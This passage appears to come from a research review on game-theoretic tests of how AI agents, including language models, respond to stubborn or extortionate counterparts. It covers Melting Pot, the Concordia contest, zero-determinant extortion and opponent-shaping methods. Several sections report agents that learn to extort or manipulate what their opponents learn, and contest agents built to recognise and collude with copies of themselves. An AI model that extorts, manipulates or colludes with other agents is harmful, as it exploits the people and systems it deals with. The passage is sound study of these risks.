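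Language models have also played Bach or Stravinsky itself. Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option when its partner alternated between the two. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), coordination improved significantly when the model was prompted to consider the other player before choosing. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated game, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These models are now old, and tests between copies of the same model are weak evidence of how it would play with an unfamiliar partner.

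Newer models may avoid some disagreement over norms because they share a preference for equal splits. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a worse joint outcome than the agents could have reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made identical requests most often and GPT-5 Mini least often. A shared norm keeps these agents from clashing with each other, but it would not help them with a counterpart that insists on a different split.

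The broadest test with unfamiliar partners is a 2024 contest described by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams built agents around the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, without knowing the final scenarios or partners. The organizers designed some partners to be stubborn, some naively altruistic and some cooperative only if others cooperated. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is a scenario's theoretical minimum score and 1 is its maximum. Negotiation, persuasion and discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered expected scores by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario called for them. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the development scenarios. The published scores don't separate agents that gave in to stubborn partners from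 agents that held out and lost the deal.

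## Melting Pot: agents placed among unfamiliar hawks

The 2024 language-model contest took its design from Melting Pot, a suite of games for testing how reinforcement-learning agents cope with strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). One game is a version of chicken in which some of the strangers play aggressively whatever the agent does.

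### Training in one group, testing in another

Researchers first train a group of agents, the *focal population*, together and with unlimited access to the game. In the test, some of these agents, which can no longer learn, play with a *background population* of bots they have never met. The bots are also trained agents, often given a special reward for one behavior, such as playing hawk. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

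In *resident* scenarios the focal agents outnumber the bots, and in *visitor* scenarios the bots outnumber them. In a *universalization* test, copies of one agent fill every place. Leibo and colleagues note that agents should do well only if their training explored behavior similar to that of the bots. Agents should therefore have difficulty with a bot that locks in a demand if no training partner ever did so.

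Melting Pot trained agents with three algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer general-purpose one; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which maximized the agent's own reward, and a *prosocial* version, which maximized the group's average reward. A prosocial agent's training partners all share its goal, so they resemble accommodating counterparts. Some later experiments have similarly trained language models on summed rewards.

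### Chicken in the Matrix

Eight players walk around a map and pick up red resources, which stand for hawk, or green ones, which stand for dove. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of chicken. Two doves get 3 each, two hawks get nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2.

Players needn't be pure hawks or doves. If a player holds ρᵢ resources of type i, it plays that type with weight

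vᵢ = ρᵢ / Σⱼ ρⱼ

A player with six hawk resources and two dove resources is three quarters hawk. If a fraction h of the opponent's resources are hawk, a pure dove earns 3 − h and a pure hawk earns 5(1 − h), so dove earns more when h is above one half.

Leibo and colleagues describe a player as more "committed" to a strategy the more of that strategy's resources it holds. This commitment is weak because a player with six hawk and two dove resources can get back to an even mixture by collecting four more dove resources, if nobody hits it first. Opponents also can't see what the player is carrying, so they have to watch what it picks up.

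The player who earns less in an encounter also drops its resources and sits out 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the winner stays in play and keeps everything it has collected. A player that gives way to a hawk therefore misses a fifth of the episode as well as getting the smaller payoff. In a tie, the player who was hit sits out, so shooting first helps even when two hawks meet.

A player that is hit can't decline the encounter. It can resist a hawk only by carrying hawk resources, which is also how it would exploit a dove. The game has no equivalent of refusing 60 while still offering 50.

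### What the agents earned

The table gives average returns, with the selfish version first and the prosocial version second. The *exploiter* is a selfish A3C agent that trained directly in the test scenario.

| Other players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 15.6 / 23.8 | 14.8 / 24.7 | 12.5 / 22.3 | – |
| Copies of itself | 14.8 / 21.1 | 14.6 / 21.7 | 11.5 / 21.5 | – |
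| Four bots, each a hawk or a dove | 15.6 / 12.0 | 14.1 / 11.6 | 12.0 / 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Seven doves | 70.2 / 26.4 | 72.4 / 21.2 | 76.7 / 33.7 | 98.9 |
| Three hawks, visiting five focal agents | 11.9 / 11.1 | 10.9 / 11.2 | 8.4 / 10.8 | 14.1 |
| Seven bots that hunt doves | 14.1 / 7.7 | 13.2 / 7.0 | 13.9 / 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Six bots that hold grudges | 30.1 / 15.6 | 26.2 / 15.6 | 24.6 / 17.7 | 36.4 |

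With their training partners, prosocial agents earned between 50% and 80% more than selfish ones. With three visiting hawks, the prosocial groups' earnings fell by more than half and the selfish groups' by between a quarter and a third, which left the two roughly level. It makes sense that prosocial agents did no worse than selfish ones among hawks, because dove is the right reply to a hawk in this game.

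They did much worse against the dove hunters, earning about half as much as selfish agents, which earned at least 92% of the exploiter's return. The dove hunters had trained with the ordinary reward alongside hawks and doves, and had learned to look for players collecting dove resources and play hawk against them. An agent known to give way risks being singled out like this, and tests with the three pure hawks alone would not have revealed that risk, because pure hawks treat everyone alike. Leibo and colleagues call the dove hunters gullible because an agent can beat them by pretending to collect dove and then playing hawk.

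The grudge-holding bots play dove until somebody plays hawk against them, then try to play hawk against everyone. Leibo and colleagues thought the best plan was probably to play dove until near the end of the episode. Yet the prosocial agents, whose high training returns suggest that they mostly played dove, earned far less than the selfish ones. This may be partly because winners stay in play, so a successful hawk gets more encounters.

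Prosocial agents earned less than half as much as selfish agents when visiting seven doves, but only because they took less from players who never fought back. A developer who wanted restraint might be pleased with that low score. The bots also did far better with prosocial agents around, although their earnings became slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial player to exploit.

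Each algorithm had only one training run per game, so the small differences in the table may be noise. The large gaps between selfish and prosocial agents are less likely to be noise, because they appeared with all three algorithms.

### How far the agents fell short

To compare games with different payoffs, Leibo and colleagues also rescale each return R:

score = (R − worst) / (best − worst)

The best and worst returns come from the agents tested in that scenario, usually the exploiter and an agent that acts at random. Among the seven doves, the random agent earned 3.9 and the exploiter 98.9, so selfish A3C scores 0.70 and prosocial A3C scores 0.24.

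In the three-hawk scenario, selfish A3C earned 84% of the exploiter's return and selfish V-MPO earned 60%. The exploiter used the same learning algorithm as A3C, so its lead suggests that A3C could have learned better replies if it had trained with the bots. Agents can exceed the exploiter's return, as selfish A3C did slightly among the mixed hawks and doves. The five exploiters facing three hawks each pursued their own reward, so they may have hurt one another. If so, a group that shared its reward could have done better.

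Two other games in the suite show larger shortfalls. In the suite's version of Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial and selfish A3C scored almost the same in training, 10.2 and 10.8. When one agent joined seven bots that always chose Bach, the prosocial version scored 1.9 and the selfish version 8.3, compared with 14.9 for the exploiter. With bots that always chose Stravinsky, they scored 0.9 and 1.7, compared with 6.5 for the exploiter. Leibo and colleagues attribute the prosocial agents' low scores to exploitation by defectors. That explanation doesn't fit this game well, because neither player gets a reward when their choices differ. The bots simply kept to one choice, and the agents failed to go along with it, much as agents with different norms of fairness failed in the repeated concert game.

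Territory: Rooms involves more serious aggression. Nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls. They can also destroy walls permanently, and a player who is shot is out for the rest of the episode. A peaceful division of territory is easy to learn, and Leibo and colleagues wanted to detect agents that learned one but "forgot self-defense." Selfish A3C earned 236.3 with its training partners, 186.4 per agent when one aggressor joined eight focal agents, and 27.3 when it was alone among eight aggressors. Prosocial A3C earned 199.4 with its training partners and 12.9 alone among eight aggressors. The exploiter earned 273.4 in that last setting.

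Selfish training therefore did not protect the agents. If they seldom fought during training, they had little practice defending themselves, whatever their reward. The best plan in that scenario was often to wait for the aggressors to fight one another and then take the empty territory. An agent facing a single committed counterpart cannot do this, because the counterpart has no other aggressor to fight.

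### More kinds of hawk

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*. It includes a two-player version of Chicken in the Matrix in which trained agents usually meet more than 50 times per episode. After each encounter, both players sit out for five steps and start again with one resource of each kind. The partners include the following:

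| Partner's behavior | Recommended reply |
|---|---|
| Always plays hawk | Play dove |
| Plays dove, but switches permanently to hawk after one or two hawk moves by the agent | Mostly play dove |
| Copies the agent's last move | Alternate between hawk and dove |
| Plays dove for a while, then hawk | Play hawk, then switch to dove |
| Plays hawk until punished, then copies the agent | Play hawk until the partner changes, then alternate |

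Many of these bots collect five or seven resources of their chosen kind before an encounter. A bot that starts with one hawk and one dove resource and collects five more hawk resources has an inventory that is six-sevenths hawk.

An agent can't at first tell a partner that always plays hawk from one that will stop if punished, but it should give way to the first and play hawk against the second. If it gives way to both, it earns 2 per encounter. Suppose it instead tests its partner by playing hawk once, and that this is enough to change any partner that can change. The agent gives up 2 in that encounter, but if the test works, the two can alternate hawk and dove, which earns the agent 3.5 per encounter from then on. Over 50 encounters, the test is worthwhile if the partner has more than about a 3% chance of changing, but it is never worthwhile in a single encounter.

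No scenario in either version of Chicken in the Matrix lets a player make a binding first move. A hawk bot has a fixed habit, but it doesn't lock in its next move where the agent can see it. The grudge-holders come closest to commitment because their retaliation is permanent, but they give no warning, so an agent learns about the threat only by triggering it. The focal agents can get stuck in mutual hawk play, but they can't lock in a counter-demand either, so the suite tests for something like capitulation more directly than for collapse.

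Agapiou and colleagues report their scores in charts, averaged over each game's scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in several games, including the suite's version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the 2021 version of that game, prosocial A3C had earned 8.7 among bots that tolerated one defection, while selfish A3C had earned 52.3. The newer version removed a rule that let winners stay in play with their resources, so that rule may have caused some of the earlier penalty for being prosocial, though the payoffs, scenarios and learning algorithms also changed.

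Normalized scores can also make agents look better than they are. In the Coin Game, the random agent lost so many points that every trained algorithm seemed to do well, though Agapiou and colleagues saw that none had learned to cooperate. *Beyond the high score* (2025) found that the top entries in a contest based on Melting Pot were more likely to score highly in scenarios that didn't require prosocial abilities, and that some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating.

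### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues replaced Melting Pot's maps with stories. Agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Teams could write their own code to store memories, do calculations or structure the shared model's reasoning.

The five settings included fruit merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In a fourth, contestants on a reality show played chicken and other small games, talking before each choice. The published description includes no rule that makes their promises binding, and teams reported that agents often said one thing and did another.

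The final round had 14 new scenarios, again with agents as residents or visitors. Most of the background players were open to cooperation, but the organizers included uncooperative ones in some scenarios to see whether agents would adapt. The organizers ranked the entries by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The top five then played one another and a baseline called the rational agent.

| Entry | Elo rank in the main evaluation | Elo rank among the final six |
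|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 5 |

The early leader chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, but it fell below the baseline when it faced the other leading entries. Three voting-based methods ranked it higher, at fourth of six. All the methods ranked taehun_cgcal first. Its author designed it to look for common ground with other agents while still considering its own expected profit. The change in leader shows how much an agent's ranking can depend on its partners, even when every agent runs on the same model.

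Only five entries clearly outperformed the rational agent across the main evaluation. In a statistical model of the agents' abilities, the best entries differed from that baseline mainly in persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, that is, at recognizing uncooperative acts and penalizing them appropriately. A restrained agent would need that skill to deter demands without committing itself to retaliation.

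Two teams tried to build in something like the handshakes that Overcooked agents learned by accident, so that their agents would recognize copies of themselves. One added a clone detector to encourage cooperation among identical agents, and the other had its agent switch strategies depending on whether it had found likely colluders. Recognizing copies could help in resident scenarios, where most players are copies of the agent under test, but the two entries came only 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo.

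The published haggling excerpts show how hard it can be to judge a concession. One merchant said she had paid two coins each for her bruised apples, offered them for one and a half, then made a deal at one and a quarter. Another kept making small, firm counteroffers and got no deal. The first may have given in too easily, or she may have exaggerated her costs and made a profit. A language model that summarized the logs credited both merchants with "cooperative intent."

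## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can adopt a fixed strategy that enforces an exact split of the gains from cooperation, whereas Melting Pot's hawks played aggressively without demanding any particular share. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* and called the unfair ones extortionate. A player who adopts an extortionate strategy and never revises it is a committed opponent, although the other player has to infer the demand from its moves.

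### How a fixed strategy enforces an unfair split

X and Y play many rounds. Each gets R = 3 in a round if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Let s_X and s_Y be their average scores over a long game. If X is the extortioner, she enforces

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Each side of the equation subtracts the 1 point per round that a player would get from mutual defection, so the equation compares the players' gains above that amount. If χ is 3, X's gain is three times Y's, whatever Y does.

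X only has to remember the last round. Her *memory-one strategy* consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. To find them, first calculate how far each outcome puts her ahead of the three-to-one target:

lead = (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1)

Then start from 1 if X cooperated in the last round or 0 if she defected, and add the lead divided by 26.

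| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | X's lead | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, X must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as she switches back. In the first two rows, the lead divided by 26 is minus her chance of switching to defection. In the last two, it is her chance of switching to cooperation. The two kinds of switch cancel out, so her lead must average zero, which is the equation above with χ at 3. Nothing in this argument depends on how Y plays. (Any divisor of 13 or more would work. Press and Dyson's own proof makes a determinant equal zero, so these are known as *zero-determinant strategies*.)

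If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She averages about 3.73 and he averages about 1.91. If Y always defects, X ends up always defecting too, and both average 1. Y can't do better than 1.91, because the equation makes the two scores rise together and both are highest when he always cooperates. His best response therefore gives X more than the 3 points she would get from mutual cooperation. If he never cooperated, he would lower his own score by 0.91 points per round and hers by 2.73.

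Even a greedier X must leave Y some reason to cooperate. As χ grows, a fully cooperative Y's score falls towards 1, while X's rises towards 4.33. The division is fair when χ = 1, and tit-for-tat is one strategy with that value.

Press and Dyson prove that Y gains no advantage by remembering more rounds than an opponent who remembers only one, and that the equation still holds if he changes his strategy quickly. They also simulated learners that took small steps towards higher scores against an extortioner with χ at 5. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached her maximum score of 3.94 and the learner got 1.59. An agent trained this way learns to give in, as it would with fixed partners in the demand game.

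Refusing makes sense for Y only if X might change her strategy. Press and Dyson compare that case to an ultimatum game, in which Y turns down a small gain in the hope of a better offer. If X has fixed her strategy, Y gains nothing by refusing. Like the obstinate types in bargaining theory, she won't lower her demand however long he holds out.

### People who refused to be extorted

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. They didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a computer. The table gives each program's chance of cooperating and its average earnings.

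| Program | First round | After both cooperated | After only the program cooperated | After only the person cooperated | After both defected | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.36 | 23.7 cents |

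The generous programs also enforced a fixed relation between the scores, but when scores fell below the payoff for mutual cooperation, the programs lost more than the person did. With all four programs, a person could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played. Students facing strong extortion made about 13 cents per round, while the program made 19.2. But the generous programs together earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortionate programs in only 34.2%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 people facing a generous program.

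When people cooperated ten percentage points less with the strongly extortionate program, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this reduced cooperation as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Such refusals limit how much an extortioner can gain. If a fraction r of opponents refuse to cooperate and the rest always cooperate, an extortioner with χ = 3 averages 1 + 2.73(1 − r) points, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation when r exceeds about 27%. Above that level, an extortioner who knew r would do better to play fair. But the students who refused gained nothing by it, because a fixed program can't respond to refusals.

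Some of the refusals may not have been deliberate punishment. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after both sides had defected, so a person who copied the program's last move would get stuck in mutual defection. The generous programs opened by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. People did tend to reciprocate, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning explains the gap, because the two kinds of program were equally complex and offered similar incentives. However, those similarities don't rule out an effect from the opening move and from getting stuck in mutual defection.

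Other experiments suggest that people give in more when refusing can't change anything. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people knew they were playing a computer and had more rounds to learn. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. By the end, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

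*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that human extortioners also didn't back down when their partners withheld cooperation, although extortion was profitable only because of an added bonus. Bargaining power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had the power to replace a partner. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who didn't use it to extort earned 22.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

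### Learning agents that discover extortion

A *naive learner* improves its own reward while treating its opponent as fixed. Two naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA, the opponent-shaping algorithm from Hutter's experiments, instead anticipates the opponent's next update. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat and cooperated. Against a naive learner, LOLA took the larger share of the gains.

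*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, an algorithm that looks further ahead than LOLA and doesn't need to know how the opponent learns. It treats a whole repeated game as a single step in a longer game. After each step the opponent learns, and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next one. M-FOS tries to maximize its total reward over 100 steps, so it can give up reward early to influence what the opponent learns.

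In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. They trained pairs of Gemma 2 2B models, which made each move by outputting a single letter. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes so that the shaper could follow how the opponent was changing.

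The table shows how the three algorithms did against naive learners. The LOLA result for chicken comes from Lu and colleagues.

| Game and algorithm | Both cooperate or swerve | Both defect or crash | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1 | −2 | −1.99 | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −1 | −2 | −1.98 | −0.51 | −2.14 |
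| Prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken, LOLA | 0 | −100 | 0.0 | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| Chicken, M-FOS | 0 | −100 | 0.0 | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| Chicken, ShapeLLM | 2 | −5 | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The LOLA agent gained about one and a half times as much over mutual defection as its opponent did, much like Hilbe and colleagues' mild extortioner. M-FOS and ShapeLLM exploited their opponents more than a fixed extortioner can, leaving them with less than they would have earned by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection, profiting from the time the learner needed to adjust.

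Lu and colleagues also paired M-FOS with an opponent that could see its next policy and play the best response to it. M-FOS, whose only goal was its own reward, settled on a close approximation of zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers, because M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the strategy, which theorists had identified only about a decade earlier. Developers could therefore produce extortionate agents without intending to.

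In chicken, the shapers made their opponents swerve almost every time, which is the outcome a shaper prefers. The ShapeLLM agent did this by swerving much less often itself from early in training. Without a shaper, each pair of naive models also settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run, so both players averaged a payoff of 2.

When two LOLA agents played each other, their aggression led to an average score of −85.96, roughly what they would get by crashing in 86% of rounds. LOLA beat M-FOS by becoming aggressive first. M-FOS began with a random policy, and LOLA moved towards going straight after one update. M-FOS then gave way, earning −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Although neither agent could bind itself, the one that could establish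 an aggressive policy first had the advantage, much as in a commitment race.

Starting out less cooperative did little to protect the language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the initial chance that the shaper's opponent would cooperate from about 75% to about 25%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up with between 0.01 and 0.07 points per round in every case, compared with 1 point for always defecting. To check whether the shaper's extra information explained its success, the researchers also gave an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes. The learner gained nothing from it in the prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken its results depended on how the two models happened to start.

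Shaping can also encourage cooperation. When the shaper earned 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, it led its opponent to cooperate in every run. Developers can also use Advantage Alignment, another shaping method, to train cooperative agents. But a cooperative goal doesn't by itself prevent capitulation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated at equilibrium while its opponent defected.

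These shapers worked by changing what their opponents learned between episodes. A deployed model whose parameters stay fixed isn't vulnerable in the same way, although it may still adapt to what it reads in a conversation. The risk is greater for agents that keep training on their interactions. Other parties who can influence those interactions could turn an agent's restraint into a habit of giving in after its developers have finished testing it.

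### Language models against extortionate programs

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five language models against Hilbe and colleagues' four programs. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They didn't train the models for the game, so the results show how existing models respond to extortion.

They used two measures. *Regime discrimination* is the model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones. The *conditional cooperation drop* is

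P(model cooperates | both just cooperated) − P(model cooperates | only the model just cooperated)

A large drop means the model stops cooperating after its partner exploits it. A negative value means it cooperates more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
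| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |

Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners. Jung and colleagues call this kind of failure to retaliate "passive compliance", and it resembles capitulation. By contrast, Qwen almost always stopped cooperating after a betrayal. Gemma and Olmo barely distinguished between the programs. A discrimination score near zero could come from cooperating with every program or with none, so it has to be read alongside the payoffs. Under extortion, the reasoning models' payoffs clustered near the mutual-defection payoff, while the instruction-tuned models' payoffs varied more and more often favored the extortioner.

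Qwen's written reasoning suggests a simpler cause than retaliation for its mutual defection with an extortioner. Qwen sometimes assumed that its partner would cooperate with a fixed probability p. Cooperating was then worth 3p and defecting was worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always higher. This calculation ignores how the partner will respond in later rounds. An agent that reasons this way will refuse an extortioner's terms, but it may also give up cooperation with a fair partner.

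Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not produce the highest total. Qwen's discrimination score rose from +0.53 to +0.80 and its cooperation drop stayed at about 0.9. It cooperated more steadily with generous partners and still quickly stopped cooperating with extortioners. Llama's discrimination score hardly moved, going from −0.12 to −0.10. (The paper's group comparison makes the reminder look more powerful, because it sets Qwen's score with the reminder against the average of all three reasoning models without it.)

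Qwen's pattern looks fairer but earns fewer points. A model that always cooperated with the strong extortioner would average about 55 points over 30 rounds, compared with 30 for one that always defected. Passive compliance is therefore close to the best response to these programs. SODE's programs never change, so it can't show whether refusal would deter a counterpart able to choose its strategy.

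The comparison with people is also loose. Jung and colleagues told the models exactly how many rounds remained and instructed them to maximize their own score, while the students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment knew only that the game would last many rounds. A known final round gives a player a reason to defect at the end, even against a generous partner.

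## Language models trained to cooperate, then paired with defectors

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to cooperate with each other and then paired them with greedy ones. This is the closest published experiment to training an agent with mild partners and then changing the opponent. However, the agents learned to cooperate, not to avoid making binding commitments, and the games offered no way to make one.

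### Trust-and-Split

The main game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each one, two players divide ten coins:

1. Each player privately receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither player knows at first which of them has won.
2. Each player sends the other one message. The players take turns going first.
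3. Both players submit the number of coins they want to keep, without seeing the other's request.
4. The game divides the coins and reveals both hands and both requests, so a lie comes out before the next round.

If the requests add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the game scales both requests down in proportion:

coins received = 10 × own request / sum of both requests

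Two players who both ask for ten coins therefore get five each. They earn the most together by telling the truth about their hands and giving all ten coins to whoever won, so a player gets 100 points in a round they win and nothing in a round they lose.

An honest player in this sense asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand. A greedy player always asks for ten. The rules imply these average payoffs per round, with the row player's first:

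| | Partner is honest | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Greedy | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Greed always raises a player's score by 2.5 points and lowers the partner's by 25, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Summed rewards and selfish rewards

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning in self-play. Agents rewarded for the sum of both players' points learned to cooperate and averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum. Agents rewarded only for their own points became greedy and averaged 27.5 with each other.

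When the researchers paired cooperators with greedy agents, the cooperators earned 17.5 points and the greedy agents earned 50.6. The greedy agents earned barely more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator, but their partners earned almost two thirds less than that.

The cooperators also did worse than the honest player in the table, who would still average 25 by asking for all ten coins with every winning hand. They must therefore have asked for fewer than ten in some rounds when the coins were worth more to them. They saw what the greedy partner had requested in each round, but their training had never rewarded them for responding to greed. This resembles capitulation, although the greedy agents made no threats.

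Selfish training led to greed in every model family that Piche and colleagues tried, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In Trust-and-Split, the selfish models told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin. Models also became greedy in two other games. The first, Split No-Comm, has three kinds of items, publicly known values and no messages. The second was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't simply recall the game. All the models cooperated to some extent at first in the prisoner's dilemma, but stopped during training.

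### Advantage Alignment

Summing the rewards produced agents that were easy to exploit, and keeping them separate produced greedy ones. To avoid both outcomes, Piche and colleagues adapted an opponent-shaping algorithm from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Policy-gradient training normally weights each action by its *advantage*, which is how much better things turned out than the agent could have expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so the weight on the agent's action in round t becomes

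A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The parts are:

- A₁(t), the agent's own advantage in this round, as in ordinary training
- A₂(t), the opponent's advantage in this round
- the sum, which is positive if the agent has done well so far and negative if it has done badly, with recent rounds counting most
- γ, a number just below 1 that discounts older rounds
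- β, which sets the strength of the whole second term

Training makes actions with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. The second term pushes in these directions:

| How the agent has done so far | Action's effect on the opponent | Second term makes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Helps | More likely |
| Well | Hurts | Less likely |
| Badly | Helps | Less likely |
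| Badly | Hurts | More likely |

The agent therefore learns to help an opponent while the game is going well and to hurt it after the game has gone badly, much like tit-for-tat. Training requires access to the opponent's rewards, but the trained model plays without that access.

The derivation of Advantage Alignment assumes that the opponent tries to maximize its own return and chooses more valuable actions more often. An opponent that has committed to a fixed demand does neither. LOLA's shaping term almost disappeared in that case, but the Advantage Alignment term need not, because it omits a scaling factor. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* compares it with LOQA, an earlier method in which that factor shrinks each past advantage when the opponent was nearly certain to move as it did.

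To apply the formula to the 100-unit demand game, suppose the agent usually expects 50, a stranger has just locked in a demand for 60, and the agent accepts such demands half the time. The lock-in has cut the agent's expected payoff from 50 to 20, a past advantage of −30. Accepting gives the agent 20 more than its average after a lock-in, and gives the stranger 30 more than the stranger's average. With the settings for Trust-and-Split (β = 2, γ = 0.96 and rewards divided by 100), the ordinary term favors accepting by 0.20 and the second term opposes it by about 0.17. The agent would still learn to accept, but with β above about 2.4 it would learn to refuse, even though this stranger can't respond to a refusal.

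*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that the second term is zero when the players are already in a Nash equilibrium. One player locking in 60 and the other accepting is such an equilibrium, so the second term would not move two agents out of that pattern once they had settled into it.

Piche and colleagues made two additions for language models. The first is a buffer of past agents. The model plays its current self in half of the training games and a saved earlier version in the other half. Fictitious Co-Play also trained with saved copies, but took them from many separate runs. The second addition is a *group baseline*. The researchers run several games with the same random hands and judge each game against the others in its group, so that a model isn't rewarded for lucky hands.

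### Results with different partners

The researchers trained eight Advantage Alignment agents from different seeds. The table gives average points per round, with the first agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents were simple scripts.

| Pairing | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
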